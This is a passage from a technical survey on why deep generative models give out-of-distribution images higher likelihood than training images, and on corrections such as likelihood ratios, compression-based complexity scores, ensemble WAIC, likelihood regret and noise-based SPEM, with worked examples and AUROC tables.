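*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this decomposition to explain the inversion. Perfect training makes $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ zero, but it can't change the entropies, which depend only on the data. If the OOD data is much more predictable than the ID data, the entropy difference can make the gap negative.

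Two bell curves are enough to produce this. Let $P$ be standard normal in every dimension, let $Q$ have the same mean and variance 0.25, and let the model equal $P$ exactly. Per dimension, in nats (the natural-log counterpart of bits),

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac12(0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25) = 0.318, \qquad H(Q) - H(P) = \tfrac12\ln 0.25 = -0.693.$$

The gap is −0.375 nats per dimension, so the OOD data has the higher average log-likelihood even under a perfect model. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference adds up to 1,152 nats.

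A higher average doesn't guarantee that most individual OOD inputs score higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the OOD input's log-likelihood minus the in-distribution input's has mean $\mu > 0$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then the OOD input has the higher likelihood in at least a share $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$ of pairs. In one dimension of the example, $\mu = 0.375$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.531$, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. But the mean and variance both grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, so with 3,072 dimensions $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ falls to 0.0012, and the OOD input has the higher likelihood in at least 99.8% of pairs.

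It is harder to say how much of the inversion on real images comes from entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments and point out that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. The Glow scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN allow a partial check. The Glow trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers, so their entropy is at most about 2.057. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 for house numbers, so its divergence from SVHN is at least 0.332. The same model uses 3.464 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which is at least 1.407 more than the entropy of house numbers. Some of this excess is the entropy of the photographs and the rest is Glow's imperfect fit to them, but the identity can't separate the two.

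Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN, which raises its entropy. With Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. The entropy explanation predicts this result, but so does an explanation based on pixel-level learning, because noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours.

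The identity does explain why comparing two models can help. If $R$ is a second model with density $r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x) - \log r(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta),$$

and the entropy of the incoming data has cancelled. Schirrmeister and colleagues' subtraction of a general image model is a score of this kind.

### The typical set

In high dimensions, the region around the peak of a density can hold almost no probability. For example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a small colour image, has its highest density at the origin. At distance $r$ from the origin, the log-density is $r^2/2$ lower. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, and this sum is rarely more than a couple of hundred away from 3,072. Samples therefore lie close to radius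 $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats below its peak.

The larger volume at that radius more than makes up for the lower density. Doubling the radius from 27.7 to 55.4 divides the density by $2^{1662}$ but multiplies the volume of a ball by $2^{3072}$. The OOD data in the entropy example lies around radius 27.7, so the model gives it a higher density than its own samples but would practically never generate it.

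The region that holds nearly all the probability is called the typical set. Information theorists define it for sequences of independent draws. For a single input, the condition becomes

$$|\log p(x) + H(P)| \le \epsilon,$$

so an input is typical if its log-density is close to the average. Nalisnick and three of the same colleagues proposed the typical set as an explanation of the inversion in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), and suggested testing whether an input lies in it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the same distinction between a model's typical set and its region of high density.

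A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers high density but doesn't produce them, which would make sense if such images together had very little probability under the model. The CIFAR-10 model uses about 1,020 more bits to encode a house number than a Glow trained on SVHN does. As a rough estimate, this suggests that images like those in SVHN together receive at most about $2^{-1020}$ of the CIFAR-10 model's probability.

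Zhang and colleagues object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If 100 coins each land heads with probability 0.75, all heads is the most probable outcome, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ sequences with 75 heads, so tossing the coins almost always gives roughly that many heads, and all heads lies outside the typical set. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences in the set with all heads gives a set of the same size and higher probability. If a set qualifies by being small and highly probable, there is no reason to flag all heads and accept the sequence it replaced.

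The objection is correct, but there can be other reasons to flag a sequence of all heads. A jammed coin-tossing machine would produce one, while no obvious fault would produce one particular mixture of heads and tails. A user who expects such faults should flag all heads. That decision depends on an assumption about OOD inputs, which the user can't get from the density of the ID data.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the OOD data, no detection score beats chance against every OOD distribution, even if it uses the true ID density. For example, suppose the ID data follow a two-dimensional standard normal, and the OOD data are made by drawing points from it and flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ. The OOD points all lie in the upper right or lower left quadrant, but their distances from the centre, and so their densities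 under the normal, are unchanged. Every score computed from those densities, including a typicality score, therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that typicality also depends on the feature used to measure it. The origin is an extremely unusual sample from a high-dimensional normal distribution if judged by its length, but an ordinary one if judged by the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length, but in 3,072 dimensions the average of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

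### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a factory makes cubes whose side $x$ varies between 0 and 1 centimetre with density $p(x) = 2x$. The density is 1.8 at a side of 0.9 and 1 at a side of 0.5, so the smaller cube looks more suspicious. Now describe the same cubes by their volume, $v = x^3$. The change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_V(v) = \frac{2x}{3x^2} = \frac{2}{3x},$$

which is 0.74 for the larger cube and 1.33 for the smaller one. The larger cube now looks more suspicious, although the cubes are exactly the same.

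Le Lan and Dinh show that such manipulation can make the density at every point equal a score chosen in advance. If the original density is positive everywhere on a convex region, an invertible map can do this for any continuous scores that never drop below some positive minimum.

The simplest case replaces $x$ by its own cumulative probability $u = F(x)$, the share of the distribution at or below $x$. The derivative of $F$ is the density itself, so

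$$p_U(u) = \frac{p(x)}{F'(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)} = 1.$$

For a standard normal variable, the points 0 and 3 have densities 0.399 and 0.0044. The cumulative distribution function maps them to 0.5 and 0.9987, both with density 1. In the new coordinates, neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish between any two points. The same construction works in many dimensions, using the cumulative probability of each coordinate given the ones before it.

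Pixel values are a choice of coordinates too. Taking the square root of pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is similar to the brightness correction in many cameras, adds $\ln(2\sqrt{x})$ to the log-density for each value $x$. A uniformly dark image at 0.04 then loses $\ln 4$ nats (2 bits) per dimension relative to a uniformly bright one at 0.64. This shift is larger than the inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is 1.075 bits per dimension.

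Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't remove the problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, some invertible map swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged. For a uniform distribution, the map rotates a small disc centred on the midpoint between the two points. The rotation is a half-turn at their distance from the centre and falls to zero at the edge. For other distributions, the map first changes coordinates to make the distribution uniform, then applies the rotation and changes back. So even if a flow's latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, the wrong inputs may end up in the dense regions of that distribution.

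Le Lan and Dinh hold that with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's result should not depend on the coordinates used to represent the input. A ratio of two densities meets this requirement because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But the ratio requires a density for OOD inputs. Bishop's rule implicitly uses a uniform one, and a density that is uniform over the side lengths of cubes isn't uniform over their volumes. Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to making an assumption about OOD data.

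This argument doesn't identify the cause of the inversion that researchers observed. CIFAR-10 and SVHN use the same pixel format, and the argument gives no reason to expect house numbers to receive higher densities than photographs. It also doesn't apply directly to discrete data, because an invertible map only relabels discrete values and leaves their probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limit but add that the choice of categories can be just as arbitrary. The inversion also occurs with PixelCNN, which can assign probabilities to discrete pixel values.

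### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues argue from the support of a distribution, the region where its density is above zero. They consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have separate supports, because one wouldn't expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model would then assign every house number zero density and reach an AUROC of 1. Changing coordinates would make no difference, since zero density stays zero. Trained models assign house numbers a high density, so under this assumption they are wrong.

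Later papers don't always describe Zhang and colleagues' position accurately. Kim and Yoon, for instance, cite the work as showing that the paradox can arise under a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues show only that a perfect model can detect OOD data less well than a wrong one if the supports overlap, and they use this result to argue that overlap is implausible.

They needed a true distribution with a known density, so they used a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. They drew 40,000 images from it, trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs, and used CelebA faces as OOD data. The smaller Glow fit new samples from the true model worse than the true model did, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but it detected the faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. Its errors had lowered the likelihood of faces more than that of ID images.

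They also prove that no detector can separate overlapping distributions without error, but that error can be negligible. The two bell curves from the entropy example overlap everywhere, yet in 3,072 dimensions squared lengths cluster around 3,072 for one and 768 for the other. A detector that measured length would almost never confuse them. A wrong model can also detect OOD inputs better than the true ID density does. The best test uses the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density, so a model can improve detection by departing from the ID density in the right direction. These consequences of overlap are a problem for density-based detection, but they are weak evidence against overlap.

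The claim that an otherwise excellent model could make the required error has better support, as the mixture of two Glows showed. The error can be even smaller if the OOD distribution covers few images. Suppose the ID distribution is uniform over a million images and the OOD distribution is uniform over a hundred others. A model that moves only 0.01% of its probability to the OOD images ranks them above the ID images. Zhang and colleagues think real datasets may be similarly unequal in size, because far more combinations of pixels look textured than smooth.

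Maximum likelihood also encourages this kind of error. It penalizes a model infinitely for giving a training image zero density but only slightly for spreading a little probability elsewhere, so trained models tend to spread probability too widely.

Negative training, which Kirichenko and colleagues used on flows, can remove the error with little loss of fit. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to PixelCNN++, with FashionMNIST as the ID data and MNIST as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average ID log-likelihood fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats per image.

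### How rare would a house number have to be?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about supports is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise on the images would make the density positive everywhere. It would, but the density could still be tiny. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and the closest possible photograph differs from an image of a house number by 20 levels in every value. The noise alone would then make the house number's log-density 200 nats per value lower than the photograph's. The entropy difference between the datasets is only about one nat per value, so the overlap created by this noise wouldn't cause an inversion.

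Stray house numbers in the training distribution are a bigger problem for a perfect model. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true CIFAR-10 distribution consists of images like those in SVHN, whose density is $q$. The density at a house number $x$ is then at least $\varepsilon\,q(x)$, so a perfect model needs at most $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ more bits to encode $x$ than a perfect model of SVHN would. If one image in a billion is a house number, that is at most about 30 more bits. The entropy difference between the two datasets, estimated from the Glow scores, is roughly 1.407 bits per dimension, or 4,320 bits per image, so house numbers would still have far higher likelihood than photographs.

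On these figures, the perfect model ranks the datasets correctly only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $2^{-4320}$, or $10^{-1300}$. The entropy estimate is crude, but even if it were ten times too large, the limit would be $10^{-130}$. People sorted CIFAR-10's web images by hand, and that process surely lets in wrong pictures at a far higher rate. A density model learns the distribution that the collection process produces, including mistakes, such as a mislabelled house number, that fall outside the intended distribution of animals and vehicles.

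So perfect training probably would not fix detection on this pair of datasets. Existing models may still have estimation error, though. Glow's density for house numbers came from what it had learned about pixels in photographs, not from a few stray house numbers in its training set. Zhang and colleagues are probably right about how today's models go wrong, but removing those errors would not guarantee a working detector.

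### Better densities and coarser features

Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate the probability that $x$ came from another distribution, rather than the density of $x$. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, which $p(x)$ alone doesn't determine.

In their simplest example, the ID and OOD data follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2. The correct model of the ID data ranks values far below 0 as suspicious, although they are even less likely under the OOD distribution than under the ID one. Its AUROC is 0.855. A model with the same variance but a mean far below 0 fits the ID data badly, yet it ranks larger values as more suspicious and reaches 0.921, the highest AUROC possible. Choosing such a model requires knowing where the OOD data lies. If the OOD mean were −2, the same model's AUROC would be 0.079.

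A better fit can also make detection worse in real models. Li and colleagues trained Real NVPs of various sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The models with the lowest likelihoods detected it poorly, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the likelihood improved. Li and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 image classifier. Gradually replacing the fitted covariance with the identity matrix made the fit worse but improved detection.

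They recommend modelling a coarse representation $h(x)$ that keeps the attributes that separate ID from OOD data and ideally nothing else. In their example, a dataset has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the images show dogs and breeds are equally common within each species, each dog breed has probability 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model that learns these frequencies gives every dog breed a probability 100 times lower than every cat breed, which is useless for detecting other animals. A model of the two species would give each 50%.

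The best reply follows from the argument about supports. A perfect model of the breeds gives a horse zero probability, so a threshold below 0.05% accepts every dog and cat and rejects every horse. How the model ranks the dogs and cats doesn't matter, so on this reply the example shows a harmless oddity of a perfect model.

Coarse features still have an advantage when the model isn't perfect. If the breed model mistakenly assigns horses a probability of 0.1%, they rank above every dog breed. The same mistake in the two-species model leaves them far below both species. Merging categories that the user doesn't need to distinguish means the ranking can stay correct despite larger estimation errors and more stray images in the training data.

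Choosing what to merge is difficult because, according to Li and colleagues, the user decides what counts as OOD. A representation can discard the very difference the user cares about. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then flagged inputs whose features lay far from those of the training classes. With dogs as OOD data, the AUROC was 0.537. The classifier had learned features that distinguish cats from vehicles, but those features hardly separate cats from dogs.

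## Can a second quantity correct the likelihood?

A second quantity can correct the best-known cases in which out-of-distribution images receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones, but several corrections fail on datasets where the plain likelihood worked. All of the corrections address the same problem, which is that an image's likelihood depends on how predictable the image is as well as how familiar it is. A detector needs a second measurement to separate the two effects. The main candidates are another density model, a file compressor, the disagreement within an ensemble, the error of an encoder, the local dimension of the data, and similarity in a pretrained feature space.

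### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a recurrent network on 250-letter DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria to predict each letter from those before it. The network's log-likelihood detected fragments from other classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. This log-likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and does little to identify a fragment's class.

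Their remedy assumes that an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ that are independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. In an image, these might be the empty surroundings and the object. A second model $p_{\theta_0}$ learns only the background, and the detector flags inputs for which the ratio

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

is low. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

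The background model has the same architecture as the first one but is trained on corrupted data. Ren and colleagues replace each letter or pixel value, with probability $\mu$, by a different one chosen at random. Values of $\mu$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked well. This might isolate the background because, at $\mu = 0.2$, a genome's GC-content falls only from 65% to 61%, while a distinctive ten-letter pattern stays intact just 11% of the time.

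The image experiments used PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. The model trained on FashionMNIST tended to give higher likelihood to images with more black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. The ratio raised the AUROC for MNIST digits from 0.089 to 0.994, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931. On bacteria, it raised the AUROC less, from 0.626 to 0.755, but still beat an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which scored 0.695.

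To get these results, Ren and colleagues used some OOD data to choose $\mu$ and the strength of an optional penalty on the background model's weights. These datasets were different from the ones in the final tests: NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces) for the clothing model, greyscale CIFAR-10 for the photograph model, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model, whose final test used bacteria discovered later. They add that simulated OOD data can replace these datasets.

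The type of damage matters a great deal. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, trained VAEs on CIFAR-10, used CelebA faces as OOD data, and changed only the brightness of the faces:

| Damage to the background model's data | 0.2× brightness | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel values | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
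| Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The detector misses nearly all the dark faces with random pixels and nearly all the bright ones with blur. A designer without OOD data can't know whether to expect dark or bright faces. VAEs may be especially hard for this method, but the ratio has also failed with flows. Kim and Yoon fixed $\mu$ at 0.2 and trained a Glow on SVHN. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 fell from 0.992 with the plain likelihood to 0.108 with the ratio.

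The identity in the previous section shows that the entropy of the incoming data cancels from the average ratio, but this doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add the condition that the background model should be no further, or not much further, from the OOD data than from the ID data. Training the background model on damaged house numbers doesn't ensure this. Neither model is trained on photographs, and if the background model fits them even worse than the main model does, the ratio makes them look in-distribution.

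### Input complexity

A file compressor can serve as the second model, and it needs no training. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, define the detection score

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits, divided by its $D$ input values. Both terms are in bits per dimension. A high $S$ is suspicious, because it means that the generative model encodes the image badly considering how compressible it is.

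They arrived at this by comparing the likelihoods of twelve datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-100, Omniglot (handwritten characters), FaceScrub (faces), TinyImageNet (photographs), TrafficSign (German road signs) and two synthetic sets, one of static and one of single-colour images. As in Nalisnick and colleagues' tests, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave single-colour images the highest likelihood and static the lowest. In a more controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged static over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

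Log-likelihood and compressed size had a correlation between −0.90 and −0.96 for Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor. When used to detect SVHN, compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.077, about as bad as Glow's 0.083. A compressor that was never fitted to CIFAR-10 can therefore account for most of the variation in Glow's likelihood across these datasets.

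Two images with made-up values show what the subtraction does:

| Image | Generative model, bits per dimension | Compressor, bits per dimension | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (ID) | 3.5 | 4.9 | −1.4 |
| House number (OOD) | 2.4 | 3.1 | −0.7 |

The house number has the higher likelihood, but the model saves only 0.7 bits per dimension over the compressor, compared with 1.4 on the photograph. $S$ therefore ranks the house number as more suspicious.

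The score is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores an image in $B$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-B}$, so $D \cdot S(x)$ is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the compressor's probability to the generative model's. Serrà and colleagues treat the compressor as a universal model suited to any image. If both models are equally plausible beforehand, a positive $S$ means the image more likely came from the universal one. They suggest zero as a possible threshold, but it would accept both images in the made-up example. A threshold based on held-out photographs would do better, since it adapts to how many bits the generative model normally saves over the compressor.

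With a modern compressor called FLIF and CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs were:

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
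| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The values in the last row should be 0.5, because those images are ID. They are higher because Serrà and colleagues took their ID scores from the training images, which the model fits better than new ones. Some of Glow's apparent success on CIFAR-100 must come from this, so it makes more sense to compare 0.736 with 0.618 than with 0.5. With PixelCNN++, the score hardly separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10's own test set.

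Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free, but the user still has to choose a compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three at 0.974 and PNG the worst at 0.787. Serrà and colleagues suggest that better compressors give a more reliable score, which fits the PNG results but doesn't help someone choose between FLIF and JPEG2000.

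They trained models only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Kim and Yoon also tested the opposite direction, with PNG as the compressor, and found that the correction can make detection worse. For a residual flow trained on MNIST, it lowered the AUROC on FashionMNIST from 0.979 to 0.341. Images of clothing are harder to compress than digits, so here their complexity helped identify them as OOD, but the score subtracts it.

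### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train several generative models and penalise inputs on which they disagree. Their score is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

and low values are suspicious. Ideally the mean and variance would be taken over all parameter settings that the training data supports. Choi and colleagues approximate this with five models that differ only in their random initialisation and training run.

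With Glows trained on CIFAR-10, using an ensemble instead of one model raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.000 for SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 for CelebA. The variance must explain these gains, because Nalisnick and colleagues had found that averaging the likelihoods of several Glows barely changed the ranking.

A small disagreement between the models is enough to cancel the difference in likelihood. In the Glow figures reported earlier, house numbers have a log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than photographs. If the models agreed perfectly on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats (about 0.02 bits per dimension) on house numbers would cancel that difference, since $48^2 \approx 2{,}300$. However, the formula subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so its ranking depends on the units. In bits per dimension the difference is 1.075, and cancelling it would take a standard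 deviation of more than one bit per dimension.

Choi and colleagues say that their own method should not work. They fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution and found that WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the origin, where samples almost never fall. If SVHN's house numbers lie inside the shell that holds the training data, WAIC should accept them. But the Glows did not map the datasets to the expected shells. Samples should lie at a radius of about 55.4, but the mean radii for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. The mean radii also varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues suspect that the likelihood of very unfamiliar images depends strongly on a model's initialisation and settings.

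That explanation does not guarantee that other kinds of model will disagree in the same helpful way. Ren and colleagues tried WAIC with five PixelCNN++ models trained on FashionMNIST and got an AUROC of 0.221 on MNIST. On bacteria they got 0.628, about the same as with one model's likelihood. Choi and colleagues had reported 0.766 for FashionMNIST and MNIST with an ensemble of VAEs, but only after retraining the VAEs with a tenth of the usual weight on the divergence term, because their first ones did poorly on every OOD dataset. They would not have noticed this problem without OOD data.

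WAIC also failed to detect CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, with an AUROC of 0.504. ODIN, a classifier-based method, reached 0.842 on the same test, so the difference is detectable, at least with class labels. The five Glow models probably differ little in the likelihoods they assign to upside-down photographs because flipping leaves the local texture almost unchanged.

### How much better could the encoder do?

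In a VAE, the encoder's error on an input can indicate that the input is out-of-distribution. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) observe in *Likelihood Regret* that many detection scores developed for other generative models fail on VAEs. They propose a score that compares the trained model with a version tailored to the input.

The encoder, with parameters $\phi$, returns the mean and spread $\tau(x,\phi)$ of a normal distribution over latent vectors. Write $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau)$ for the resulting lower bound on the log-likelihood. The likelihood regret is

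$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\tau}\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau(x,\phi)).$$

To compute it, one starts from the encoder's output and adjusts $\tau$ for this one image until the bound stops improving. Salehi and colleagues explain that the trained model should already be close to ideal for an ID input, so the adjustment gains little, while an OOD input leaves more room for improvement.

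Each bound falls short of $\log p_\theta(x)$ by a divergence from the true posterior, $p_\theta(z \mid x)$. The decoder is the same in both, so the log-likelihood cancels for each individual input:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathrm{KL}[q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)] - \min_\tau \mathrm{KL}[q_\tau(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)].$$

The remainder is the encoder's avoidable error. For example, suppose $z$ is standard normal and the decoder adds standard normal noise to it. The true posterior for $x = 10$ is then normal with mean 5 and variance 0.5. An encoder trained on values near zero might return a mean of 3 with the correct variance. The regret is $(5-3)^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 4$ nats, regardless of the likelihood the model assigns to $x = 10$.

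Xiao and colleagues report that likelihood regret gave the best overall results among the methods they tried on VAEs. Choi, Yoon and colleagues point out two drawbacks. It needs a separate optimisation for every input, and it doesn't carry over to other kinds of model. A flow, for example, computes its latent vector exactly, so it has no encoder error to measure. The regret will also be small for any OOD input that the encoder handles well, so it becomes less useful as the encoder generalises better.

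To avoid these costs, Choi, Yoon and colleagues estimate how far the model's parameters would have to move if the input joined the training set. Let $g(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ be the gradient with respect to the parameters, and let $F$ be the average of $g g^\top$ over ID data. For each layer they compute

$$g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x),$$

which is large when the input pulls the parameters in directions that the training data rarely does. This takes one backward pass through the network, plus an approximation of $F$, whose full version would have millions of rows. They then standardise the layers' values and use the largest. On the CelebA faces of varying brightness, the AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976.

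Havtorn and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, compare levels within one model. A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent vectors, and the lower ones tend to hold detail while the upper ones hold more abstract content. The ordinary bound $\mathcal{L}(x)$ takes all of them from the encoder. A second bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$, takes only the layers above $k$ from the encoder and lets the model generate the lower ones from those. The detection score is

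$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

A model trained on clothing might reproduce a digit well from its low-level detail but badly from its abstract content alone, so the difference is large. The comparison works only if the upper layers hold abstract content. If the model does not use them, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ is poor for every input and the difference mostly reflects how much detail the image contains.

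### High density and almost no probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) pairs the likelihood with local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a point. A detailed photograph has many more of these directions than a plain image, because most changes to a plain image's pixels would make it stop being plain.

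A region that is thin in many directions has so little volume that it can hold almost no probability even at very high density. For example, suppose a 100-dimensional model has two well-separated clusters. The main one has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The other has a standard deviation of 1 in 50 directions and 0.1 in the remaining 50, and holds only $10^{-20}$ of the total probability. The smaller standard deviations multiply the second cluster's density by $10^{50}$, so its typical points have $10^{30}$ times the density of typical points in the main cluster. However, only about one in $10^{20}$ samples from the model would come from the second cluster.

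In a model trained on photographs, house numbers may occupy a thin region that holds little probability. The local dimension helps to distinguish this region from a thick one that holds a lot. The combined test accepts an input only if its likelihood and local dimension are both high enough. An unfamiliar, complicated image should fail because its likelihood is too low, and an unfamiliar, simple image because its local dimension is too low.

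One can estimate the dimension by adding noise. If the data lies on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ spreads it over the other $D-d$ directions, and the density near the surface is proportional to $\sigma^{-(D-d)}$. The log-density therefore falls at a rate of $D-d$ as $\log\sigma$ grows, which gives $d$.

The method relies on OOD images being either less likely or simpler than the training images. CIFAR-100 photographs are presumably neither when the training set is CIFAR-10. The method could also wrongly flag plain images from the training distribution, such as a black T-shirt in FashionMNIST. Kim and Yoon group this method with input complexity, and both do measure how simple an image is, although local dimension is computed from the generative model and compressed size isn't.

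### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's own method changes the image instead of the formula. They had shown that noise added to SVHN removes the inversion, but a detector doesn't know in advance which images are OOD. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore adds more noise to images that look less like the training data:

1. Pass every training image through a ResNet-152, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors after clipping unusually large values.
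2. For a new image, find $\lambda$, its highest cosine similarity to any stored vector.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to every pixel value, with $\alpha = 0.4$ in the main experiments.
4. Compute the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image, and flag the image if it is low.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a similarity of 0.95 gives noise of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.80 gives noise of 0.08. Where noise dominates the fine detail, this fourfold increase adds 2 bits of entropy per dimension, more than the 1.075-bit inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

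Kim and Yoon tested five pairs of datasets, each in both directions, using a residual flow. They also ran a variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The AUROCs, with the two earlier corrections for comparison, were:

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity | Ratio | SPEM | Noise only | $\lambda$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
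| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
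| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Unlike the ratio and the complexity score, SPEM does not perform badly in any of the ten cases. But the noise-only variant does at least as well in nearly all of them, even though the flow receives no information from the image.

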